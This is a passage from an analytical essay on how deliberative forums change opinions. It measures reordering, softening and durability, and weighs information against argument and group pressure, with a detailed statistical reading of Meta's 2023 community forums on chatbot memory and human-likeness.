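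Goyal and colleagues ask a further question, which is whether people change places relative to one another. They analyzed two of Meta's online forums. The 2022 forum was about virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, with 6,101 controls. The other was the 2023 forum that discussed silent memory, with 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls. For each question they took every possible pair of people and checked whether the one who gave the higher rating before still gave the higher rating afterwards. Their measure, Kendall's τ (tau), is

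τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share that swap

If everyone moves up two points, no pair swaps and τ is 1. The five people in the table above form ten pairs. Ana overtakes Ben, Carla and Dev, and Ben overtakes Carla, so four pairs swap, six keep their order, and τ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

In the 2022 forum, τ was lower among participants than among controls on 69 of 71 questions, and in 2023 on 41 of 44. So deliberation reordered people on nearly every question, but it added only a little to the reordering that happened without it. The median τ in 2022 was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls, which means that about 38% of pairs of people swapped order among participants and 35% among controls, who only answered twice. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%.

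The extra reordering is consistent with both persuasion and conformity within small groups. Goyal and colleagues take it as a sign that people reconsidered their views, since people who all drifted toward a single average would keep their order. But the 2022 forum had 2,069 small groups, and if members drifted toward their own group's average, people from different groups would swap places too.

Spread changed differently from order. When controls simply answered a second time, their ratings nearly always moved slightly closer together. In 2022, their variance (the usual measure of spread) rose on only 2 of the 71 questions, while among participants it rose on 28 and fell on 43. In 2023, it rose on 4 of 44 questions among participants and on 1 among controls. Depending on the question, deliberation can leave people disagreeing more than before, and a forum that ends in sharper disagreement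 hasn't necessarily gone wrong.

The third measure is softening, the tendency of people with extreme ratings to move toward the middle. Much of this would happen without any discussion, through *regression to the mean*, so not all of it can be credited to hearing the other side. Suppose a hundred people each average 8 over time, but on any given day a random half answer 10 and the rest answer 6. When asked again a week later, the people who said 10 will average about 8. They will seem to have softened by two points, though nobody has changed their mind. The ends of the scale add to the effect, because someone who starts at 10 can only stay there or move down.

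Goyal and colleagues measure softening as the correlation between people's first ratings and their later change, with the sign reversed. Call it S. If r is the correlation between the first and second ratings, and the spread stays the same, then

S = √((1 − r) / 2)

S is 0 when everyone repeats their first answer (r = 1) and about 0.71 when people answer at random both times (r = 0), even though random answerers have no views to soften. The controls in 2022 had a median S of 0.582, which implies that r was only between 0.3 and 0.4. Their first ratings therefore only weakly predicted their later ones, even without any discussion in between.

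Participants' opinions softened only slightly more than controls' did, typically by 0.019 in 2022 and 0.048 in 2023. Even this difference may not be separate from reordering, because S rises whenever r falls, so any reordering of people's ratings also registers as softening. For the 2022 forum, a fall in r of less than 0.05 would be enough to produce the whole difference.

The same caution applies to the most striking results from America in One Room. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 averaged 6.49 after the weekend, and on all 26 divisive proposals the people who started at the extremes moved inward, which was almost the only direction they could move. Fishkin and colleagues compared them with the controls and found a significant difference on all 26, so deliberation softened these views more than regression to the mean alone would have. But the 3.5-point drop on refugees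 includes both effects. In Australia, Luskin and colleagues also found that a person's initial vote strongly predicted the direction of change, and dismissed the result as "substantively uninteresting" for the same reason.

### How much survives

Studies of minipublics have mostly surveyed people just before and just after the event, as the review *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* points out, so they capture only short-term change. America in One Room is an exception. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, went back to participants and controls in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's ratings of the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages were:

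| Policy area | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

Less than a third of the shift on immigration remained, and about an eighth of the shift on the economy, but nearly all of a small shift on health care lasted. These figures don't account for changes in the control group. Once the researchers adjusted for those, the long-term effect on policy views appeared to vanish. Over the weekend, Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" had also risen from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats from 20 to 35, but both ratings later fell back.

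Fishkin and colleagues don't think this undermines the method. A minipublic is supposed to show what people think while the arguments are fresh, and afterwards the participants went home to their usual news and an unusually bitter election campaign. That defense is reasonable for deciding what to recommend now. It is weaker for a company that wants a rule people will still accept next year, since its users won't have the arguments fresh in their minds either. But ten months of campaigning is a harsh test, and opinions about chatbot memory might face less pressure to revert.

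Knowledge gained through deliberation seems to last longer than changes of opinion. After three months, Danish participants still remembered what they had learned. The Australians knew more after the referendum than at the end of their weekend of deliberation, perhaps because they had looked up answers to questions they thought they had missed. The American participants had become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although nobody had taught them this in Dallas. If people remember the facts but return to their old opinions, knowing the facts was not enough to sustain the new ones.

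Fishkin and colleagues also found a difference in voting intentions a year later, in October 2020. Among participants, 59.5% intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. Among the controls, the gap was under 4 points. This is surprising, because political scientists usually find votes harder to shift than views on policy. But the result compares the two groups at one moment, not how much each group changed, so it depends heavily on the groups having been alike to begin with.

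The researchers tested this with a model that predicted the controls' votes from their answers before the weekend, including their views of each candidate and party. When they applied the model to the participants, it was about right for most but underestimated support for Biden among people with middling policy scores. They explain this as a "civic awakening". Participants followed the campaign more closely and were more likely to feel that their opinions were worth hearing, and this may have led some to connect their policy views with their vote. If so, the lasting effect of the weekend was on how people engaged with politics rather than on the positions they had reached in Dallas.

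### Whether people notice that they have changed

Evidence from Finland suggests that asking participants afterwards whether an event changed their minds is a poor substitute for surveying them before and after. Researchers there ran a one-day minipublic on nuclear power in 2006, with 135 participants, and a two-day one on immigration in 2012, with 207. They asked participants for their views on the subject before and after each event, and also whether they thought their position had changed. About one in five at each event said that it had.

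These reports were only weakly related to the measured changes. At the immigration event, the correlation between reporting a change and actually moving in either direction was 0.19, and for nuclear power it was close to zero. People were somewhat better at noticing when they had crossed from one side of a question to the other, with correlations of 0.24 on immigration and 0.19 on nuclear power. The nuclear result disappeared, however, under a method that used only the rank order of the answers. Those who had become more extreme were, if anything, less likely than others to say they had changed.

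The researchers expected people in groups that mixed supporters and opponents of immigration to be more aware of changing their views than people in like-minded groups, but they found no reliable difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that participants weigh the arguments and then knowingly revise their views. They might still have responded to good arguments without keeping track of their original views.

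Regression to the mean could explain why some people's ratings changed when they said their views hadn't. If a person's rating drifts from 7 to 5 partly because she answers a little differently each time, she may be right that her view hasn't changed. The Finnish comparison can't distinguish people who overlooked a real change from people who correctly denied a spurious one.

Self-reports are an unreliable way to judge a forum. In *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*, Knobloch and Gastil (2021) surveyed participants in fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which 20 to 24 people spend several days studying a ballot measure. Participants who rated the discussion highly also tended to be satisfied and to feel they had learned enough, but their ratings were less closely related to how much they thought their opinions had changed. A company that asked its forum's participants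 how the weekend went could get very positive answers and still not know whether the forum had changed what they thought about silent memory.

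## Whether information, argument or group pressure causes the change

Suppose support for silent memory falls during a forum but doesn't change in the control group. The company then knows that the forum lowered support, but not how. Some participants may have learned for the first time that chatbots can keep old conversations. Others may have heard a good argument about consent, or noticed that everyone else on the call disapproved.

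Fishkin's case for following deliberated judgments holds only if facts and arguments caused most of the change. The political scientist Michael Neblo, in *Change for the Better?*, calls this a "buried premise". Advocates argue that governments should use more deliberation because it is attractive in theory and changes opinions in practice. That conclusion follows only if deliberation changes opinions in the way the theory describes. If the causes have no moral weight, the event wastes money. If people are deferring to status or going along with the group, deliberation makes existing inequalities worse.

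Persuasion can also produce large shifts in opinion, so the size of a shift doesn't supply the missing premise. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and after eight weeks it had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 21 points, more than the rise in support for a republic over the Australians' weekend in Canberra. A company might shift opinion on silent memory by as much by having a chatbot argue its side, but the result wouldn't be a deliberated judgment.

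Showing that a change lasts doesn't help much to identify its cause either. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers told a chatbot to persuade people of a stance chosen in advance. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### Information and private reflection

Participants in a forum usually get a briefing before they meet, so some of the change in their opinions may not require discussion. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer reported such a result in 2003 from an Australian citizens' jury, a small minipublic whose members hear evidence and then discuss it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding: attitudes shifted more while people gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions.

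A similar pattern appears in EuroPolis, a Deliberative Poll in which 348 people from across the European Union met outside Brussels for three days in May 2009 to deliberate on immigration and climate change. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, reports their average answers at three points in time, on scales from 0 to 10.

| | When recruited in April | On arrival | End of the event |
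|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance toward immigrants | 5.47 | 5.56 | 5.64 |
| Seriousness of immigration as a problem | 5.35 | 6.12 | 6.57 |
| Support for fighting climate change even if it hurts the economy | 5.87 | 6.29 | 6.65 |
| Seriousness of climate change as a problem | 7.53 | 7.94 | 8.31 |

On all four, more than half of the movement had happened by the time people arrived, after they had received the briefing but before they had met. This is limited evidence that the briefing caused the movement, because a European election campaign was under way and nobody interviewed the control group at that point.

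The timing of a change in opinion is also an imperfect guide to its cause, because whatever comes first gets the first chance to change people's minds. If the briefing has already convinced someone that silent memory is a bad idea, the discussion can't convince her of it, even if it would have done so without the briefing.

In an experiment by Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind and MIT, the 1,173 Americans in the final sample first read a short neutral text on one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave their opinion on a seven-point scale. For the next seven minutes, some watched an unrelated video. Others wrote down what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. The rest talked to a chatbot that asked about the same things without taking a side. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

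During those seven minutes, people who talked to the chatbot changed their answers by an average of 0.42 points, counting moves in either direction, compared with 0.30 for the writers and 0.24 for the people who watched the video. The order reversed in the discussion that followed, when the video group moved by 0.70 and the chatbot group by 0.55. Over the whole experiment, all three groups moved by nearly the same amount, between 0.73 and 0.79.

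So the chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that would otherwise have come during the discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer's jurors might likewise have changed their minds mostly during discussion if it had come first. The chatbot experiment can't show whether reflection alone would have been enough, because everyone went on to a discussion. About 17% of the video group changed their answer after watching something irrelevant, so some of the changes in the other groups probably didn't come from reflection either.

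People who reflected alone in writing ended up with slightly more extreme opinions than those who watched the video (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations). This was one of many exploratory comparisons, but it fits the theory that people thinking alone mostly come up with reasons for what they already believe, and need someone else to supply the objections.

The experiment was mainly meant to improve the discussions. A language model scored each message on criteria such as whether the writer gave reasons, treated counterarguments with respect and looked for common ground. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video, so about 62% of them did better than the typical video group. The gain came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed.

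These scores measure the quality of discussion, not whether opinions are correct. Three people can be courteous, give reasons and still misunderstand how a policy works. Opinion also moved in the same direction however people had prepared, so the better discussions didn't lead to different conclusions. Perhaps the important arguments came up in nearly every group, or the improvement in discussion was too small to matter.

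Two studies did not find that the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, as we would expect if information caused the change. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, compared 264 people's opinions with their scores on 31 factual questions before and after a 2004 online Deliberative Poll about the American presidential primaries. Gains in knowledge did not predict changes of opinion. Smets and Isernia, in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*, found that scores on a six-question quiz had a negligible effect on attitudes at EuroPolis.

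But a quiz can easily test the wrong facts. Most of Westwood's questions were about candidates' positions on the issues, and a person could learn all of those without learning anything relevant to free trade. The size of the foreign aid budget, by contrast, is directly relevant to whether to cut it. Westwood also points out that his participants discussed the best-known controversies of the year, while many other polls cover obscure subjects that people form opinions on as they learn about them. Silent memory is probably more like the obscure subjects.

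### Argument

Some of the best evidence that arguments change minds comes from Neblo's study, because he could match changes in opinion to what people had said. In 1995 he had 270 students at six Midwestern universities discuss three political issues in 54 groups of five, without moderators. The students gave their opinions privately about five weeks before the discussions and about five weeks after.

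Before discussing affirmative action, 113 students chose the position that it is always illegitimate. In the recordings, they nearly always opened by attacking quotas. Others replied that an employer can look for a wider range of applicants, or give race some weight, without having a quota. Afterwards, 61 of the 113 had moved to one of those two milder positions. None had moved to the strongest position on the list, which sounded as though it might involve quotas, so the argument did not support it.

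Conformity could produce the same pattern, because none of the 54 groups chose the strongest position either. But the students gave their final answers in private, more than a month later, when they had little reason to keep pleasing the group.

The discussions about gay people serving in the military are harder to explain by conformity. Black students had been more opposed than white students, but many became less opposed after someone compared the ban to the racial segregation that President Truman had ended in the army, a comparison that had special meaning for them. On the third issue, a flat tax, the groups had little information, and more than a third of them confused a flat tax with a simpler tax. On that issue, 211 of the 270 students gave the same answer before and after the discussion.

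Westwood tried to measure the effect of argument directly. He and a team of coders went through transcripts of 75 hours of talk from 15 groups and recorded who was speaking to whom and how well each speaker justified the point. About 89% of remarks answering a particular person included some justification, compared with 69% of remarks to the group as a whole.

He then counted how many justified remarks each participant received from people more liberal or more conservative than they were. On all four issues he could test, each such remark from a more liberal participant predicted a move of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale in the liberal direction. Those from more conservative participants predicted smaller moves in the conservative direction on three of the four issues.

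Regression to the mean could produce some of this apparent persuasion. If someone's first answer is at the conservative end of the scale, nearly everyone who speaks to her is more liberal, so nearly every remark she receives counts as liberal. If that first answer was partly due to chance, her second will also tend to be more liberal, whatever anyone said. Westwood's model adjusts for how far people started from the middle of their group, but it adjusts for which side they started on only indirectly, through things like party. People also choose whom to answer, and they may choose those who seem open to changing their minds. A firmer test would have to randomize which arguments people hear.

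Sanders tested five explanations for the opinion changes at EuroPolis. Participants might have been unusually open to change, learned more, taken part in better discussions, moved toward the average of their small group, or found the briefing, experts, politicians or other participants convincing. He concluded that "none is satisfactory", because different factors seemed to matter for different people and subjects.

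I would be wrong to treat this as evidence against argument, though, because Sanders had to measure it so indirectly.

Only seven of the 25 groups had transcripts coded for quality, so he relied on participants' own ratings of how good the discussion was and how useful they found each source. The Finnish events suggest that people are poor judges of whether they have changed their minds, and they may be no better at judging what changed them.

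EuroPolis participants also came to feel more European and to think better of the EU. Arguments about the topics are unlikely to explain this, because the agenda covered only immigration and climate change. Sanders suggests that three friendly days with people from other countries may have been enough to cause it. An earlier EU-wide poll had no such strong effect, so this doesn't always happen. But people in a forum about chatbots might similarly come to like the company that invited them, which could affect their ratings of its proposals.

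Smets and Isernia, studying the same event, found that people's existing outlook predicted their opinions much better than knowledge did. Deliberation strengthened the link between people's general feelings about immigrants and their views on who should be admitted. People may have worked out what their values imply, as Fishkin hopes, or they may have used the new material to defend what they already felt. The measure of outlook also included questions such as whether immigration increases crime, so it isn't surprising that the answers predict other opinions about immigration.

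Among Neblo's students, by contrast, ideology strongly predicted opinions on affirmative action before the discussions but hardly predicted them afterwards. So deliberation doesn't reliably bring opinions closer to people's general outlook or move them away from it.

### Group pressure

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the idea that discussion improves opinions. He draws on experiments in which discussion moved groups toward a more extreme version of the view they already leaned toward. Psychologists call this *group polarization*. For example, a group in which eight of ten people mildly oppose silent memory would be strongly opposed to it after discussion.

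Neblo describes two causes of the change. People in the minority go along with the majority, and the group hears more arguments for the side that most of its members already favor. The second cause makes it hard to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of group pressure. If each of the ten people contributes one new argument, the group hears eight against silent memory and two for it. Every member could weigh all ten honestly and still end up more opposed than if they had heard five on each side.

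In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues checked for such effects in 21 Deliberative Polls. Their data covered 372 small groups and 139 issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs. They put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three things for each pair.

*Homogenization* means that the group's opinions become more alike. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of its members' opinions before and after, then

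H = s₁ − s₂

*Polarization* means that the group's average moves toward the end of the scale it was already nearer to. If A₁ and A₂ are the averages before and after, then

P = (A₂ − A₁) × S

where S is 1 if the group started above the midpoint of 0.5 and −1 if it started below.

*Domination* means that the average moves toward the views of the group's more advantaged members, such as men or people with more education or income. Here

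D = (A₂ − A₁) × R

where R is 1 if the advantaged members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. (This D is unrelated to the difference in differences.)

Suppose a group's average support for silent memory falls from 0.40 to 0.30 and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.25 to 0.22. Then H is 0.03. The group started below the midpoint and moved further down, so P is −0.10 × −1 = 0.10. If the men's average started at 0.35, below the group's, D is also 0.10. All three are positive, which is the pattern critics worry about.

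Across the 21 polls, the results were close to zero.

| | Average | Share of pairs in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination, by type of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Groups became slightly more alike, but they moved toward the middle a little more often than toward the extremes. They also moved away from the views of their advantaged members slightly more often than toward them. These effects were small even though the average participant moved by about 0.2, equivalent to two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

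Luskin and colleagues reason that social pressure should push most groups the same way, toward agreement, extremes and the views of the advantaged, while weighing the merits has no built-in direction. They found little such pattern, so they conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits.

The first half of this argument is convincing, because 2,601 pairs should have been enough to reveal polarization if it were a strong and regular result of Deliberative Polls. The inference that good reasons caused the change is less secure. People who answer partly at random also produce no strong pattern, and the analysis has no control groups. The slight homogenization might have occurred without any discussion, since the controls in Meta's 2022 forum nearly always moved closer together just by answering twice. The effects of group pressure can also cancel out in the average, if one group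 follows a forceful member who favors silent memory and another follows one who opposes it.

The result also depends on how the organizers run the event. Besides collecting opinions privately, Deliberative Polls assign people to groups at random and discourage shows of hands. Luskin and colleagues expect more distortion when a group must agree on something, so their findings are less reassuring about a citizens' assembly that votes on recommendations.

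Neblo's groups did have to reach a decision, and he found no polarization either. Before the discussions, he had asked the students whose opinions they respected. On affirmative action and military service, they tended to end up closer to the group members they respected, especially when the discussion was better. Friendship and trust had no such effect. The students may have listened more carefully to those they respected, which is a sensible way to use limited attention.

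The flat tax discussions were more worrying. Students with dominant personalities strongly influenced their group's decision, which they didn't do on the other two issues, and students from racial minorities had less influence than others. Neblo suggests that when people lack the knowledge to judge an argument, they rely on the speaker's confidence and status instead. A forum on how chatbots store conversations could easily have the same problem if the briefing is poor, because a participant who sounds technical may be hard to contradict.

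### Designs that could separate the causes

The evidence is strongest for argument backed by facts, although the clearest experiment on it didn't involve groups. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI talked to people about conspiracy theories they believed, and the researchers removed one element of its approach at a time. When they told the AI not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments, it reduced belief much less. When they let it use facts and counterarguments but removed the instruction to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with that instruction. The experiment treated facts and reasoning as a single element, so it can't separate their effects.

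The evidence that argument changes opinions in group deliberation comes mostly from transcripts and correlations. Information given beforehand probably matters too, but studies have rarely separated its effect from that of private reflection or the discussion that follows. Strong, regular polarization looks unlikely in a well-run Deliberative Poll, but nobody has ruled out subtler kinds of conformity, such as following a confident speaker.

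A forum on silent memory could separate the briefing from the discussion by randomly dividing people into four groups. One gets neither, one only reads the briefing, one only discusses, and one does both. Call their average changes N, B, T and BT. Then

effect of the briefing alone = B − N

effect of discussion alone = T − N

extra effect of combining them = BT − B − T + N

If the last figure is negative, the effects of the briefing and the discussion partly overlap, as those of reflection and discussion seemed to in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If it is positive, people need the facts before discussion helps much.

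This takes more people than most forums have. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a 0.6-point effect of the briefing alone would need about 200 people per group to reach statistical significance. An extra effect of the same size would need about 400 per group, or 1,600 in total. The real number would be higher, because people who talk to each other don't change their opinions independently.

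Researchers could separate argument from conformity by showing some people the arguments from a discussion, without revealing who made them or how many agreed, and showing others only how the group had voted. If the vote alone moved people nearly as far as the arguments did, conformity could explain much of the change in an ordinary forum. This result wouldn't be conclusive, because someone who knows little about chatbot memory might reasonably take a lopsided vote as a sign that other people had spotted a problem.

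## What changed when people deliberated about chatbots in the Meta forums

Meta's forums show how far opinions about chatbots moved and in which direction, but they can't show whether the briefing or the discussion changed anyone's mind, because none of them used that four-group design. Meta's list of its forums starts in 2022, with a pilot on climate misinformation (257 people in five countries) and a much larger forum on virtual worlds. The first forum about chatbots took place over a weekend in October 2023. Chang and colleagues published the average ratings of participants and controls on 36 questions, so that forum is the best place to look for an effect.

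### Four forums in one weekend

The forums had 1,545 participants: 336 in Brazil, 402 in Germany, 414 in Spain and 393 in the United States. Another 1,108 people served as controls. Meta chose the countries. Participants met only people from their own country, so Chang and colleagues treat the event as four separate deliberations. A change in one country may be an accident, so it helps to be able to check whether it also appears in the other three.

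To find these people, YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels, and a third of them said they were interested. Overall, 38.9% of those invited took part, with turnout ranging from 31.7% in Brazil to 44.0% in Spain. Chang and colleagues claim too much when they conclude that the results generalize to each country's whole population because YouGov weighted the answers. Weights can make up for a shortage of young men, but not for a shortage of people who find AI boring or would never join a survey panel. Comparing participants with controls doesn't solve this problem, because the controls had all expressed interest too.

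### What moved

The table gives the participants' average ratings before and after the forum, from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The figure in brackets is the difference in differences, which is the participants' change minus the control group's change. An asterisk means that this figure is statistically significant at the 5% level.

| AI chatbots should… | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
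|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations, even if the user is not informed | 5.08 → 4.02 (−1.15*) | 4.14 → 3.23 (−0.46) | 5.04 → 4.34 (−0.49*) | 5.11 → 4.15 (−0.59*) |
| use past conversations if the user is informed | 7.88 → 7.76 (0.05) | 7.35 → 7.10 (−0.39) | 7.17 → 7.67 (0.90*) | 6.87 → 6.96 (0.00) |
| use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 7.95 → 8.27 (0.57*) | 7.60 → 7.84 (0.33) | 7.32 → 8.15 (0.99*) | 6.98 → 7.50 (0.51*) |
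| be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 3.94 → 3.32 (−0.52*) | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.19) | 3.20 → 2.78 (−0.23) | 3.30 → 2.76 (−0.42) |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 6.14 → 6.54 (0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (0.70*) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |
| respond to the user's emotional cues, only if the user is informed | 6.69 → 7.16 (−0.01) | 7.02 → 7.42 (0.62*) | 5.86 → 6.57 (0.61*) | 6.01 → 6.13 (0.15) |
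| be open to any use, including romance, if the user is informed | 4.63 → 4.70 (−0.35) | 3.77 → 4.31 (0.60*) | 4.11 → 4.41 (−0.08) | 4.40 → 4.55 (0.11) |

German opinion on covertly humanlike chatbots shows why the brackets matter. Participants' support fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69 that would be highly significant on its own. But support among the German controls also fell, from 3.53 to 3.02, a drop of 0.50. So

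D = −0.69 − (−0.50) = −0.19

which is not significant. Most of the fall also happened among people who had stayed at home. Participants' support for this proposal fell significantly in all four countries, and only in Brazil did it fall significantly further than the controls' did.

Deliberation may still have had an effect on the Germans. With groups of this size, a difference in differences generally had to reach about half a point to be significant, so a real effect of 0.2 or 0.3 could easily have gone undetected.

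Opinion changed most consistently on silent memory. Before the weekend, 43.7% of American participants favored it and 35.7% opposed it. Afterwards, 34.0% favored it and 51.8% opposed it. Opinion in Spain also reversed, with support falling from 44.9% to 37.9% and opposition rising from 36.2% to 47.2%. Brazilians had been evenly split and ended up opposed by nearly two to one. Germans had opposed it from the start, and more of them did afterwards.

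A company that relied on the first questionnaire in the United States or Spain would have concluded that people were mildly in favor. Deliberation doesn't account for all of the reversal, though, because the initial support was so slight that it also reversed among the controls, who only answered the questionnaire twice. Their average fell from just above the midpoint of the scale to just below it in both countries (from 5.07 to 4.85 in Spain).

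Reversals like this were rare. Only seven of the participants' roughly 140 average ratings across the four countries crossed the midpoint between the first questionnaire and the end of the forum. Three of those were on silent memory. Three more were on the general question of whether chatbots should be humanlike, where the Spanish moved toward yes and the Germans and Americans toward no. The seventh was a small American shift toward letting chatbots draw on the views of local organizations regardless of those organizations' human rights records.

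The wording of the proposals also made more difference than deliberation did. In the first questionnaire, Americans rated the use of past conversations at 5.11 if the user is not informed and 6.87 if the user is informed. This 1.76-point gap is about three times the effect of deliberation on the rating for use without informing the user. In the other countries, the gap was between 2.1 and 3.2 points. Deliberation widened it in every country, reaching 2.81 in the United States, but a poll that included both versions would have shown that people wanted users to be informed, even without a forum.

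Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) correctly reports that a majority accepted the use of past conversations as long as people are informed. It also says that agreement "rose as a result of the deliberations", but this holds only for Spain, where agreement rose from 73.1% to 84.4%. Agreement fell slightly in Germany and hardly changed in Brazil. In the United States it rose from 67.2% to 74.5%, but the average rating rose by only 0.09, the same as in the control group. The claim would be more accurate for the version that also lets users delete their history, which gained support in all four countries.

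### How many of the changes are real

Comparing participants with controls on 36 questions in each of four countries took 144 tests. Thirty were significant: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States.

When deliberation has no effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. So if the forum had changed nothing at all, 144 tests would be expected to produce

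144 × 0.05 = 7.2

significant results. Thirty is far more than that, so the forum almost certainly changed some opinions. But several of the thirty may be accidents, and the asterisks don't show which.

When there are many tests, statisticians usually require stronger evidence from each one. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.05 / 144, or about 0.00035. Chang and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests. Only four of the thirty results have p-values below 0.001, so at most four would pass. Three of them concern past conversations: support fell in Brazil for silent memory, and rose in Spain for memory with notice and memory with deletion. The fourth is a rise in German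 support for taking information mainly from the user's national organizations.

The Bonferroni correction is so strict that it would discard real effects along with chance results. In its 2026 report on AI glasses, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used a milder correction when it compared people with different levels of education. This correction limits the share of false positives among the significant results, and it would suit the 2023 results too.

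The American results are the weakest. Four of the 36 results were significant, not many more than the two or so expected by chance, and in three of those four, the participants started apart from the controls and then moved closer. On memory with deletion, participants started at 6.98 and controls at 7.49, and both finished at 7.50. On whether chatbots should cite only peer-reviewed science or major news outlets, participants started at 6.41 and controls at 6.96, and both finished at 6.76.

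This is a problem because regression to the mean will tend to close any part of the starting gap that arose by chance, and the difference-in-differences estimate will include that narrowing in the effect of deliberation. The American groups started almost level on silent memory, so that result doesn't have this weakness.

The problem is larger in Germany. Participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 questions before deliberation, and five of the eight significant German results are on those 13. In all five, the change was in the opposite direction to the starting gap. On romantic use, for example, participants began at 3.77 and controls at 4.83, so participants had more room to rise.

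One of the five is misleading if read alone. German participants became slightly less favorable to using a chatbot's help in a relationship without telling the other person (3.16 to 3.04). The difference in differences is still +0.45 and significant, because the controls' support fell much further.

The Brazilian result on silent memory passes this check. Participants there started 0.67 points below the controls, and the gap grew to 1.83 points as the participants' support fell by a point and the controls' rose slightly. If the initial gap had been due to chance, it should have shrunk.

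These weaknesses matter when the forum is used as a standard for judging other influences on opinion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) uses the opinion changes in four American Deliberative Polls, including this one, as a normative benchmark for chatbots' influence on people's views. It treats influence as more acceptable if it matches the effects of deliberation. But the American figures give clear evidence of those effects on only one question about chatbots, the one on silent memory.

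### Whether the countries moved together

Four countries make it possible to ask whether deliberation pushes opinion about chatbots in a common direction. If it had no effect, each difference in differences would be about equally likely to come out positive or negative, and all four countries would agree in sign with a probability of

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8

That would be four or five of the 36 questions. They agreed on ten.

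The proposals on silent memory and covert human-likeness were the only two of the ten that moved down everywhere. They are also the only two that include the words "even if the user is not informed". The other eight moved up everywhere. Three of these limit what a chatbot does with personal data, by letting users delete their history, asking permission to use their online activity, or giving standardized answers that don't rely on user data. The remaining five favor predictable answers from chatbots meant for information, three kinds of established source, and the perspectives of national organizations as long as these respect human rights.

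Opinion seems to have moved in a common direction, toward notice, control and reliable information, but the evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the individual changes were small, and the questions overlap, so someone who comes to care about sources will probably raise several ratings at once. Participants in all four countries also worked through the same agenda, with arguments that the same advisory committee had vetted. If the briefing's arguments for notice were especially persuasive, opinion would move toward notice in every country, and a different briefing might not have had that effect.

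On most other questions, opinion changed differently across countries. Relative to the controls, support for drawing on the perspectives of international organizations, even where they conflict with local ones, fell significantly in Brazil and rose significantly in Spain. Support among Spanish participants rose relative to the controls on 29 of the 36 questions, and ten of their 11 significant changes were increases. In Brazil, five of the seven significant changes were decreases.

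The countries also split over chatbots that help someone with a relationship without the other person knowing. This proposal resembles silent memory, except that the person kept unaware is not the user. Support fell in Brazil, but it did not fall comparably in Germany or Spain after accounting for the controls. In all four countries, more participants opposed the proposal than favored it both before and after deliberating, so they had some concern for the other person. But if deliberation simply made people dislike secrecy, support should have fallen similarly in Germany and Spain.

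Participants also answered a question about how often a chatbot should tell users that they are talking to a machine. Deliberation did not make people want as much notice as possible. The share choosing each answer changed as follows.

| How often | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With every reply | 28% → 27% | 20% → 12% | 22% → 6% | 34% → 19% |
| Every few questions | 19% → 22% | 27% → 35% | 29% → 43% | 27% → 37% |
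| When the user first registers | 37% → 43% | 47% → 49% | 39% → 45% | 30% → 39% |
| Never | 12% → 4% | 4% → 3% | 5% → 5% | 6% → 3% |

Support for a reminder with every reply fell in all four countries, significantly so in all but Brazil. It had been the most popular answer in the United States. People apparently decided that constant reminders would be a nuisance and moved to options that still inform the user. This counts in favor of deliberation, because a group only competing to sound protective would have had no reason to give up the most protective option.

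It is hard to check these shifts against the control group, because Chang and colleagues compare the groups only on an average score for this question, and the score is odd. The American average of 2.18 before deliberation matches the percentages if the four answers count as 1 to 4 and "don't know" counts as 5:

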